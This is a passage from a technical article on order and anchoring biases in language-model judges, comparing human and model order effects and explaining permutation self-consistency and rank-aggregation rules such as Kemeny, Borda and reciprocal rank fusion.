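Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if he were innocent. They used these answers and the person's previous estimate to calculate the next estimate under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Among those who judged every piece, the actual and calculated estimates did not differ significantly at any stage. But Bayes' rule gives the same final result in any order if the strength of each piece is fixed, so it would not by itself explain an order effect. People may have rated the same piece as stronger when it came late, or small errors may have built up over eight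 pieces. This comparison would not detect such a build-up, because each calculation started from the person's own previous estimate.

The belief-adjustment model deals with one opinion about one claim, while a judge of many candidates has to compare them. The model applies most directly when the judge gives each candidate a score and can revise it. Judges who pick one winner probably behave more like the wine tasters, who tended to defend their current favourite.

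### The same test on people and models

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models six simplified Polish criminal cases that an earlier study had given to judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. The incriminating evidence came either before or after the exonerating evidence. Half the time the judge rated guilt only at the end, and otherwise it gave a first rating halfway through as well. These are the average final ratings, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty):

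| Judge | Ratings given | Incriminating first | Incriminating last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | End only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Halfway and end | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | End only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Halfway and end | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | End only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Halfway and end | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to the evidence that came last, and a rating halfway through widened the gap between the two orders for all three. The belief-adjustment model predicts this direction for step-by-step judging. In people, the halfway rating moved the final one towards the latest evidence, but in GPT-4o it raised the final guilt rating in both orders. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its average gap by 0.32 points but did not remove it. The models had to answer with a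 bare number, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they could reason in writing first.

The newer model was much less sensitive to order, but across a wider set of models, newer ones may be more sensitive. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, studied whether it matters if a judge updates its beliefs as the evidence is presented or only at the end. In many of the models, the timing produced position biases opposite to those in people. The biases were also stronger in newer models than in older ones.

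The two studies could both be right. Bessis and colleagues compared only two models on one kind of case, and a model can improve on that kind while others get worse on other kinds. Together, the results show that a model won't necessarily share the order effects found in people, and that the next version won't necessarily have smaller ones.

Timing may affect a model differently because it still has the full text of earlier material, while a juror at the end of a trial has only a memory of the first witness. If someone asks the model a question halfway through, its answer becomes part of the text it reads before answering the next one. That could reinforce its first opinion or lead it to correct that opinion, and results for models show both effects.

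In some recent tests, models relied most on what came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gave seven models conflicting pieces of evidence, and all seven relied mostly on the first piece. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one short piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral text. The evidence changed the stated beliefs of four model versions more when it came first. No later evidence contradicted it, so the result can't come from models failing to revise a belief after contrary evidence.

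The way a model receives the evidence can matter as much as the model itself. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) had models search for evidence step by step, starting from a page of results that contained one document for a wrong answer and one for the right answer. Swapping the two documents revealed a detectable preference for whichever answer came first in nine models, with effects of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When models received five documents in full at the start, the study detected an effect in only one of ten, though these models also had fuller evidence than the searching ones. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, people who judged step by step favoured the latest evidence, so the searching models and these people seem to show opposite order effects. But the tasks are quite different, because a searching model decides what to open and when to stop, while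 the people had to read everything.

### Human labels as a standard

Developers often test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. If the people and the model saw the candidates in the same order, a shared position bias raises their agreement, and opposite biases lower it. For example, if two answers are equally good and people choose the first 70% of the time, a model with the same bias agrees with them in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and a model that chooses the second 70% of the time agrees in 42%. The first model looks better only because it shares the people's bias. Shuffling the answers separately for the people and the model brings both figures to 50%.

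Randomised presentation can also correct the labels themselves, but only if each rater gets a separate shuffle. Suppose answer A is better than answer B. Raters prefer A 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, an average of 60%. A majority vote then picks A with these probabilities:

| Raters per pair | Separate shuffle for each rater | One random order shared by all raters |
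|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% |

Adding raters makes the label more reliable when each rater sees a separately shuffled order, because the order effect averages out, but slightly less reliable when all raters see the same order. A large group almost always chooses A when A comes first and usually chooses B when B comes first, so as the group grows, the label depends more on the one random draw that set the order. The raters may agree very closely with one another, and their agreement doesn't reveal this bias.

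The calculation assumes that the order effect is the same size whichever answer comes first. If a good answer gains more from first place than a weak one does, averaging over both orders still treats the two answers equally, but it doesn't give exactly the preference people would have without an order effect. Collecting separate scores instead of choices doesn't avoid order effects either, because raters usually score many answers in a row and, like skating judges, may score the early ones more cautiously.

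Bruine de Bruin points out that randomising the running order of a contest gives every contestant the same chance of a good position but does not reduce the effect of position. Each contest has only one running order, so the result still depends on the draw, even though the draw is fair. Likewise, when one person chooses once among sixteen proposed solutions, the choice still depends on their order, even if software shuffled them first.

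Human labels can therefore serve as a standard for order effects only when many people have judged each set in separately shuffled orders. The table shows that with one to three raters per set, even labels from well-shuffled sets contain a lot of error. For mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers, a developer can instead test whether the judge picks a correct candidate. Essays and advice have no such check, so a study should at least report how many people judged each set and whether each saw a different order.

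## Do earlier candidates and scores anchor later judgements?

A score already in the prompt can influence a later judgement, and so can the previous candidate if the judge uses it as the standard for the next. Both can make the result depend on the order of the candidates. A developer may also have the judge compare every candidate with a reference answer. This can affect which candidate wins, but it doesn't favour any place in the list because the reference answer is the same for all candidates.

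The idea of anchoring comes from experiments on people. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. This shift towards the anchor is called assimilation. The opposite is contrast, as when an average essay looks good after a poor one. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite an example from search research, where people who had first assessed irrelevant documents gave higher ratings to later ones.

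### A score already in the prompt

Some systems have a model revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and the score from one round can remain in the prompt for the next. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of such a score by having eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality.

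Each judge saw every text with three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, chosen at random between 0 and 3.99. With four temperature settings and 100 calls for each combination, this made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third prompt with the plain one.

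| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically clear for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. Neither of the two increases in acceptance was statistically clear. Acceptance depends on how many scores lie close to the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's acceptance rate fell more than DeepSeek-R1's, although its average score fell much less. The average drop in score was only 0.05 for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other three types of text.

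Every planted score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise a judgement. Each score also implied that the text had already failed once. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score itself, because the attempt count appeared with it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing lower when the prompt gave an earlier score, but the value of that earlier score hardly mattered. The average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when it gave an earlier score. The probability that the new score began with a 5 fell from 93% to zero, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like response. If the model had averaged the earlier score with its own impression, 1.0 would have lowered the result more than 3.9. Llama-3.2-3B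 showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger Llama models barely responded.

But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the planted score, as ordinary anchoring predicts. The threshold may therefore come from the one creative text rather than from the model.

The summary was also used to test two remedies: instructing GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring, and instructing it to disregard earlier scores and attempts.

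| Instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither the instruction to reason nor the warning reduced the total effect. Reasoning left the anchored score almost unchanged and raised the unanchored one, which widened the gap. With the warning, the value of the planted score no longer mattered, but a fixed drop in the judge's score remained.

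Warnings worked better in a test with categories instead of scores. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 cases from a messaging company's compliance system into three classes, with or without a planted wrong label. The label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was shown. On another 222 cases, which an older classifier had mislabelled, showing GPT-4.1 the old label cut the share it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. The warning raised these figures to 29.7% and 22.5%, but didn't close the gap. A warning that works for one task may not work for another, so it is safer to leave the old score out.

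A language model may also give too much weight to the first of several scores. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, estimated how much each reviewer's score contributed to the decision to accept a paper. The first review had a weight of 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for human committees. The sample was only 50 papers, so the difference could be due to chance.

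The experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues involve one text and an earlier score for that same text, so applying their results to lists is an inference. If every candidate lost the same amount, the winner would stay the same. But when a judge scores a list from top to bottom, it sees no earlier scores when it scores the first candidate. Suppose three candidates would get 4.0, 4.3 and 4.2 if judged separately, and seeing one or more earlier scores lowers a candidate's score by 0.41, GPT-4.1's average drop. The judge would then give them 4.0, 3.89 and 3.79, and the worst candidate would win because it came first.

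### Several scores in one response

To save money, developers often put many items in one prompt and have the judge write all the scores in a single response. The judge's earlier scores then become part of its input for each new one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this setup directly by giving open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters batches of 25 items to label: social-media comments by harm, pupils' short answers by correctness, and reviews by star rating. The items were independent of one another, not rival answers to one task.

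Placing the same items in new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions about comments and short answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. Deciding whether a review deserved at least four stars was easier, and only 3–4% of those decisions changed.

Some of these changes came from having different neighbours, which can't happen when a judge sees the same rivals in a new order. A better test for lists is to keep an item in its place and reorder the others. This changed 6–15% of decisions about comments and short answers, while regenerating the same prompts individually changed only 0.5–2.1%. The decision on the first item, which the model scores before it has written any other score, changed in 4.0% of cases, compared with about 10–12% for the other places tested.

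To separate the effect of earlier scores from that of neighbouring texts, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it scored a chosen item. They edited one or the other, then read the model's probabilities for the next score. The ranges cover five models scoring comments and short answers.

| Edit | Decisions about the chosen item that changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores taken from another batch | 7–23% |
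| Neighbouring texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier scores lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| The model's own earlier scores shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier scores replaced by those the same items got alone | 2–12% |

Both the earlier scores and the neighbouring texts influence the next decision. Replacing both changed no more decisions than replacing one, so their effects aren't additive. The models were less certain when the texts and scores came from different batches, so part of the effect may come from the mismatch an edit creates between them.

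Overall accuracy would hardly reveal any of this. A standard measure of how well the scores separated the two human-labelled groups changed by at most 0.033 when the models scored items in batches. Xie and Alanwar explain why with a simple model in which the scores follow a normal distribution and the decision depends on a cut-off at the median. If an item's scores in two contexts have correlation ρ, the decisions differ with probability

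arccos(ρ)/π

When context accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, ρ is 0.99 and 4.5% of decisions change. At 10%, ρ is 0.90 and 14.4% change. A small shift in scores can therefore change many decisions, and it can likewise change which of several close candidates is chosen in best-of-n selection.

Earlier verdicts also matter when the judge gives them in separate turns of one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The most common verdict over ten calls differed between the two conditions in 15.3% of cases, ranging from 6.4% for meals to 29.3% for code, though some of these differences must be due to chance. The direction of the effect is unclear, because Temkit concludes that a history of verdicts pushes models towards "no", but by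 the paper's own formula the reported averages show a shift towards "yes".

The clearest evidence on the direction of the effect comes from relevance scoring, where the items are documents retrieved for the same query. Chen, Liu and colleagues began each batch with four or eight passages that were either all highly relevant or all irrelevant, followed by the same moderately relevant passages. Two OpenAI models and Llama 2 13B showed a contrast effect, scoring the later passages lower after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches and showed a slight reversal in the longest. These are old models, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the earlier passages from the effect of the scores the model gave them.

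This contrast effect is the opposite of what Kapetanovic and colleagues found, which was that a low earlier score lowered the next one. A plausible explanation is that judges treat an earlier score for the same text as evidence about that text, but use another candidate as a standard of comparison. In a list, contrast would help a candidate that follows weak rivals and hurt one that follows strong ones.

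*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared the scores LLMs gave to passages in a batch with the scores they gave to the same passages one at a time. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro scored passages far lower in a batch than alone, except at the very front of the batch, while GPT-4o's scores were close in both settings. When the list was split into smaller batches in its original order, scores could peak again at the start of each batch. This makes passages from different batches hard to compare, since one may score higher only because it came first in its batch.

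Candidate order can still affect a judge's choice when earlier scores are hidden. Frohmann and colleagues had models score all the candidates at once, with the same placeholder in the prompt where each grade would go, so no score could influence another. Even so, when the candidates were shuffled into ten random orders, an untrained preference model's top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others on 65.4% of queries. The other candidates' texts and a candidate's own position are therefore enough to change the result.

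Xie and Alanwar edited the written scores of independent items, but no one seems to have done this for rival answers to one task. How strongly one answer's score anchors the next in best-of-n selection is therefore unknown.

Earlier scores can also affect later ones when a judge rates a single candidate on several qualities. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, factual consistency and two other qualities in one response. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. A general impression of each summary could cause this high correlation without any anchoring. But GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed less with the experts' when it rated coherence third or fourth (0.36 and 0.37) than when it rated coherence first (0.40), which suggests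 that the earlier scores had some effect.

Judging each criterion in a separate call helps. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring each quality of an essay in its own call halved the influence of a shared impression. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of the two judges more lenient.

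Scoring candidates in separate calls needn't cost much more than scoring them in a batch. Many providers charge less for text that a prompt shares with an earlier one, and Xie and Alanwar work out when this discount offsets the cost of repeating the instructions. Let S be the number of shared tokens, L the tokens in one item, k the batch size and c the fraction of the normal price charged for repeated text. Scoring an item alone costs the equivalent of cS + L input tokens, while scoring it in a batch without the discount costs S/k + L per item. At c = 0.1, separate calls are cheaper for batches of fewer than ten. The comparison leaves out output tokens, and some providers discount only long shared texts. Separate scoring also doesn't compare candidates directly, so close ones may tie.

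### Anchors chosen on purpose

A developer can use anchoring deliberately by showing the judge a scored example. Lail and Markham (2026) tried this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four answers that the judge scored separately. The judge saw the same example for all four answers to a question, so the example couldn't favour an answer because of its place in the order.

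GPT-5.4 picked the right answer for 71.7% of questions without an example. A good example raised this to 72.4% and a bad one to 73.8%. An example from a different kind of task helped as much as a good one from the same kind, so the judge may have gained a general sense of the scale. The gains are no larger than the baseline's margin of error of about two points. They also disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer, which gave 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one.

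A reference answer is a stronger kind of anchor, because the judge compares every candidate with it directly. Benchmarks use one to reduce the number of judge calls. With 22 models, comparing every pair takes 231 calls per question, while comparing the others with one reference model takes 21. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters. They used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on 750 questions and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all pairs.

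With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, as the reference gave the highest Kendall correlation with the full ranking, 0.96. Using o3, the strongest model, gave the lowest, 0.82. Weak models also made poor references. Across five judges, the correlations for the best and worst references differed by 0.13 to 0.19.

Comparing candidates with a reference separates two of them only if they get different verdicts. The judge preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions provided little information about how the others compared. Distinguishing clear wins from slight ones, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that two models got different verdicts on a question 45% of the time with o3 as the reference and 61% of the time with o3 Mini.

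A middling reference isn't the best choice for finding one winner. Suppose a perfect judge compares each of 16 candidates with a reference and records only which of the two is better. It then picks a winner at random from the candidates that beat the reference, or from all 16 if none does.

| Candidates that beat the reference | Pairs of candidates with different verdicts | Chance of picking the best |
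|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 1 | 13% | 100% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% |
| 8 | 53% | 13% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% |

A reference in the middle separates the most pairs but leaves eight candidates tied for first place. A benchmark can break such ties by averaging over hundreds of questions, but best-of-n selection has only one question. Its ideal reference would fall between the best and second-best candidates, and a developer can't identify such an answer in advance. Some tournaments get closer by making the current winner the reference for the next comparison, although the reference then depends on the order again.

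## How does permutation self-consistency work?

Permutation self-consistency has a judge rank the same list in several shuffled orders, then returns the ranking that agrees best with all the resulting rankings. It needs only the judge's written output, so it works with commercial models that can't be retrained. Tang and colleagues adapted it from self-consistency, a method for reasoning problems that samples several answers from a model and keeps the most common one. A majority vote doesn't work for rankings, because twenty rankings of ten candidates may all be different.

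### The algorithm

1. Draw m random orders of the n candidates. Tang and colleagues used m = 20.
2. Put each order into a prompt with the same instructions, and have the judge rank the list.
3. Translate each answer back to the original candidates. If a prompt lists C, A, D and B as numbers 1 to 4 and the judge answers 2 > 4 > 1 > 3, its ranking is A > B > C > D.
4. Return the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the m results.

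In symbols, if σ₁ to σₘ are the translated rankings and d is the Kendall tau distance, the output is

σ̄ = argmin over σ of Σᵢ d(σᵢ, σ)

This is called the Kemeny ranking, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed the rule in 1959. It doesn't have to match any of the m rankings.

Random shuffles change each candidate's neighbours as well as its position, so they also average out some of the effect that one candidate has on the next. Plain rotation leaves that effect in. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel. Tang and colleagues report that twenty parallel calls took at most 25% longer than one, though they used about twenty times as much computation.

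### Combining five rankings by hand

Suppose a judge ranks three candidates presented in five shuffled orders, and returns A > B > C three times and B > C > A twice. Three candidates have only six possible rankings, so the total distance for each is easy to calculate.

| Possible output | Distance to A > B > C (three runs) | Distance to B > C > A (two runs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
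| B > A > C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A > C > B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C > B > A | 3 | 1 | 11 |

The Kemeny ranking is A > B > C.

Borda counting gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If three rankings order the candidates A, B, C and two order them B, C, A, then A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, so B wins.

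Both rules depend only on how many runs put one candidate above another:

| | Above A | Above B | Above C | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Kemeny puts A first because A beat each rival by three runs to two. Borda gives B more points because B beat C in all five runs, while A beat C in only three. That result depends on C, even though C never came first. Without C, A would beat B by three points to two.

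The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, criticised Borda's rule for this in 1785. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, retells his example of 81 voters, in which Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21. Borda's rule elects Paul, with 109 points to Peter's 101, because Paul beats Jack by a larger margin than Peter does. Condorcet thought votes about Jack were irrelevant to the choice between Peter and Paul. But when votes are noisy estimates of quality, the votes about Jack may well be relevant. In the example with five runs, A came last twice, which is some evidence that A isn't very good.

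Search engineers often use a third rule, reciprocal rank fusion. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed it for merging the results of different search systems. Each candidate c gets the score

Σᵢ 1 / (k + rᵢ(c))

where rᵢ(c) is the candidate's rank in run i and k is a constant, usually 60. In the example, A scores 3/61 + 2/63 = 0.0809 and B scores 3/62 + 2/61 = 0.0812, so B wins narrowly. With k = 0, first place would be worth twice as much as second, and A would win by 3.67 to 3.5. The two candidates tie at k = 1.

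A large k makes the rule behave much like Borda counting. In a list of twenty with k = 60, moving from second place to first raises a candidate's score only 1.7 times as much as moving from twentieth to nineteenth. Cormack and colleagues included k to limit the influence of a single system that ranks a document unusually high. They chose 60 in a pilot that merged 30 versions of one search system. The exact value mattered little. Average precision, a measure of search quality, was 0.207 at k = 0, 0.215 at k = 60 and 0.210 at k = 500.

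Cormack and colleagues suggest that their rule beat a majority-based one because one or two systems that ranked a document very high could raise it substantially in the combined ranking. That helps when the systems use different information. It is less useful when every ranking comes from the same judge, since a run may rank a candidate unusually high only because of its position in that prompt.

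The choice of aggregation rule made little difference to Tang and colleagues' results. The Kemeny ranking beat reciprocal rank fusion in 8 of 10 comparisons, but by an average of only 0.23 points out of 100, and it beat Borda counting by about 0.4. When GPT-3.5 sorted arithmetic expressions, a single run scored 64.0, Borda counting 74.6 and Kemeny 75.2, so nearly all the gain came from combining the runs. The sorting tasks were also scored by Kendall correlation, which favours Kemeny because it minimises Kendall tau distance.

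Kemeny rankings are harder to compute than Borda scores, and no known algorithm is fast for every long list. Programs avoid checking every ranking by choosing which candidate in each pair goes first. They look for the set of choices that agrees with the most votes without forming a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. This took less than 0.05 seconds for lists as long as those Tang and colleagues used.

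### What the proofs assume

Tang and colleagues prove two statements about what happens as the number of runs grows. Both assume that the candidates have a true ranking.

The first result applies when each run puts a random subset of the candidates in the correct order relative to one another and places the rest at random, independently of the other runs. The probability that the Kemeny ranking equals the true ranking then approaches 100% as the number of runs grows.

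The other statement adds shuffling. A judge might correctly order the candidates in the first five places and order the rest haphazardly. If the input order never changed, it would order the same five candidates correctly in every run. Shuffling puts different candidates in those places each time, so the correctly ordered subset becomes random, as the first statement requires.

The proof looks at one pair of candidates at a time. If both belong to the correctly ordered subset, the run gets the pair right. Otherwise, the run is on average no worse than a coin toss. The chance of reversing the pair is therefore at most 1/2 − δ, for some positive δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that most of the m runs reverse the pair with probability at most e^(−2mδ²). A list has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that the majority is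 wrong about any of them is at most

n(n − 1)/2 × e^(−2mδ²)

This shrinks to zero as m grows. If the majority is right about every pair, the Kemeny ranking is the true ranking.

The formula gives only a very weak guarantee after twenty runs. If each run correctly orders a subset of s out of ten candidates, a given pair falls within that subset with probability s(s − 1)/90, and δ is at least half of that. The table shows how many runs are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the whole true ranking.

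| Candidates in the correct subset, out of ten | Chance that it includes a given pair | Runs needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 27,550 |
| 5 | 22% | 276 |
| 8 | 62% | 36 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound, so fewer runs would often be enough. Still, the proof shows only that the method eventually works under its assumptions, which could take an impractical number of runs.

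The formal statements also contain a slip, because they require only that the correctly ordered subset be non-empty, and a subset of one candidate contains no pair. A judge that ranked everything at random would meet this condition, but no number of runs could recover the true ranking from its answers. The subset needs at least two candidates, which matches the paper's informal description of "at least one correctly ordered pair".

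A more serious problem is that the method assumes all remaining errors are random. Suppose the true ranking is A > B > C > D, but the judge returns B > A > C > D whatever order the candidates are shown in. Every run gets only the A–B pair wrong, but the Kemeny ranking will also get it wrong, however many runs the developer adds.

Huang and colleagues, who use shuffled orders to choose the most factual answer, doubt that the runs are independent, because all the runs share the same model, prompt and candidates. If the errors are perfectly correlated, repetition doesn't reduce them. The shuffles are independent only as samples of the judge's own preferences, so more runs bring the result closer to what the judge prefers on average over all orders, which may not be the truth.

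The proof needs only that, for every pair, the judge ranks the better candidate higher in more than half of all possible orders. This condition is easier to interpret than the original assumptions, and it shows when combining runs makes the result worse. If a judge ranks a pair correctly in 60% of orders, the majority of 21 runs is right 83% of the time. If it ranks the pair correctly in 40% of orders, the majority is right only 17% of the time, so a single run would be better.

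### Two biases that shuffling cannot repair

If a judge always picks the candidate listed first, every candidate gets the same number of votes over all possible orders, because each is listed first equally often. Shuffling cancels the bias, but the votes contain no information about quality.

A developer might not notice, because a few random shuffles rarely produce an exact tie. With four candidates and five runs, some candidate wins a majority by chance 41% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time with twenty runs.

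Shuffling works much better if the judge sometimes responds to content. Suppose it picks whichever candidate is listed first in 60% of calls and the best candidate in the other 40%. In a single pass over four shuffled candidates, the best one wins 55% of the time, which is the 40% plus another 15% when it happens to be listed first. Each of the others wins 15% of the time. Over twenty runs, the best candidate gets 11 votes on average and each of the others gets 3, so the best candidate nearly always wins the vote.

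Shuffling doesn't remove a bias that follows the candidate, such as a preference for long answers. If a judge always ranks answers by length, all its rankings agree and their total distance from the Kemeny ranking is zero, as it would be for a perfect judge. A developer can therefore use a large total distance to detect disagreement between runs, but can't conclude from a small one that the judge is right.

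### The original experiments

Tang and colleagues first tested the method on three sorting tasks with known answers, using 100 lists for each. In the first, the models sorted ten arithmetic expressions, such as 3 / 5 and 2 − 9, by value. In the second, the models put ten words in alphabetical order, five of them neighbours in the dictionary to make the task harder. In the third, the models put the shuffled sentences of school mathematics problems back in order.

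The table shows Kendall correlations with the correct order, multiplied by 100. The first number in each cell is the median of twenty single runs, and the second is the score after combining all twenty.

| Model | Words | Arithmetic | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3 → 59.9 | 8.7 → 24.2 | 6.1 → 21.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 65.4 → 78.8 | 16.7 → 26.0 | 42.7 → 46.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 74.6 → 81.0 | 27.9 → 31.3 | 61.1 → 71.2 |
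| Zephyr-7B | 30.7 → 60.8 | 13.2 → 32.2 | 34.5 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.3 → 74.2 | 34.7 → 52.9 | 46.7 → 65.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 82.1 → 88.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.9 → 92.0 | 83.5 → 89.6 | 88.4 → 90.5 |

Every score rose, and models that started lower usually gained more. The average relative gain of 51% overstates the method's benefit because it includes gains from very low scores. Llama-2-7B nearly tripled its score on arithmetic but still put only 62% of pairs in the right order. On the same task, GPT-4's average number of reversed pairs per list fell from 3.7 to 2.3, out of 45.

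The models ran at temperature zero, so almost nothing but the order changed between runs. The gain therefore came from combining different orders. It doesn't show that the models favoured particular positions, because shuffling can also change the answer in ways that follow no pattern, and averaging reduces those errors too.

The original self-consistency method gets varied answers by raising the temperature, typically to between 0.5 and 0.7. Tang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 0.75 with twenty runs and found almost no effect, except on the scrambled sentences, where higher temperatures made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much worse. They suggest that ranking, unlike a reasoning problem, doesn't have several ways to reach the answer. But in the sorting prompts they told the models to give only the result, so the models had no chance to try different ways. The explanation may not hold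 for a judge that reasons before answering.

This test also seems to have kept the shuffling. If so, it shows only that temperature adds nothing to shuffling. Huang and colleagues got unsteady results from repeating a single order, which is more direct evidence that random variation can't replace shuffling.

With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, five runs gave on average 67% of the benefit of twenty runs across all tasks, and runs beyond the first five to ten added little.

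Tang and colleagues also had models rerank passages for the 2019 and 2020 test sets from TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations. RankVicuna is the open reranker trained on shuffled lists. BM25 is the older search system, which matches words, and SPLADE++ is the stronger one. The table shows how much twenty runs raised or lowered the score (out of 100) for the top ten passages, compared with ordinary ranking.

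| Judge and method | Search system | Change, 2019 | Change, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one list of 20 | BM25 | +0.54 | +1.98 |
| GPT-4, one list of 20 | BM25 | +4.00 | +4.71 |
| GPT-4, one list of 20 | SPLADE++ | +3.66 | +6.55 |
| GPT-3.5, windows over 100 | BM25 | +2.77 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4, windows over 100 | BM25 | +0.66 | +0.64 |
| GPT-4, windows over 100 | SPLADE++ | +1.37 | +4.38 |
| RankVicuna, windows over 100 | BM25 | +1.87 | +0.19 |
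| RankVicuna, windows over 100 | SPLADE++ | −0.46 | −0.67 |

The score rose in 14 of the 16 cases. Tang and colleagues count 13, apparently because they compare the GPT models' scores with the best of three ordinary runs instead of the median. Against the best run, GPT-3.5 with windows also scored lower on the 2020 set, 62.70 to 63.20.

On single lists from BM25, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about the same, at roughly 61 points on the 2019 test set and 58 on the 2020 set, but GPT-4 gained much more from permutation self-consistency. Tang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4's mistakes were spread more evenly across positions in the prompt, which makes them easier to average out.

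"Found in the Middle" attributes RankVicuna's poor results to its training, which had already made it less sensitive to order. Shuffling also removes the advantage some rerankers get from an already sorted list. This would explain why RankVicuna's scores fell on lists from SPLADE++ but rose slightly on lists from BM25. The SPLADE++ lists score 73.1 and 72.0 without reranking, while the order of the BM25 lists contains less information.

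### Shuffling inside sliding windows

The lists of 100 passages were too long for one prompt, so Tang and colleagues applied permutation self-consistency within each sliding window. The judge ranks the window's twenty passages twenty times, seeing them in a newly shuffled order each time. The Kemeny ranking of those twenty results replaces the old order before the window moves on.

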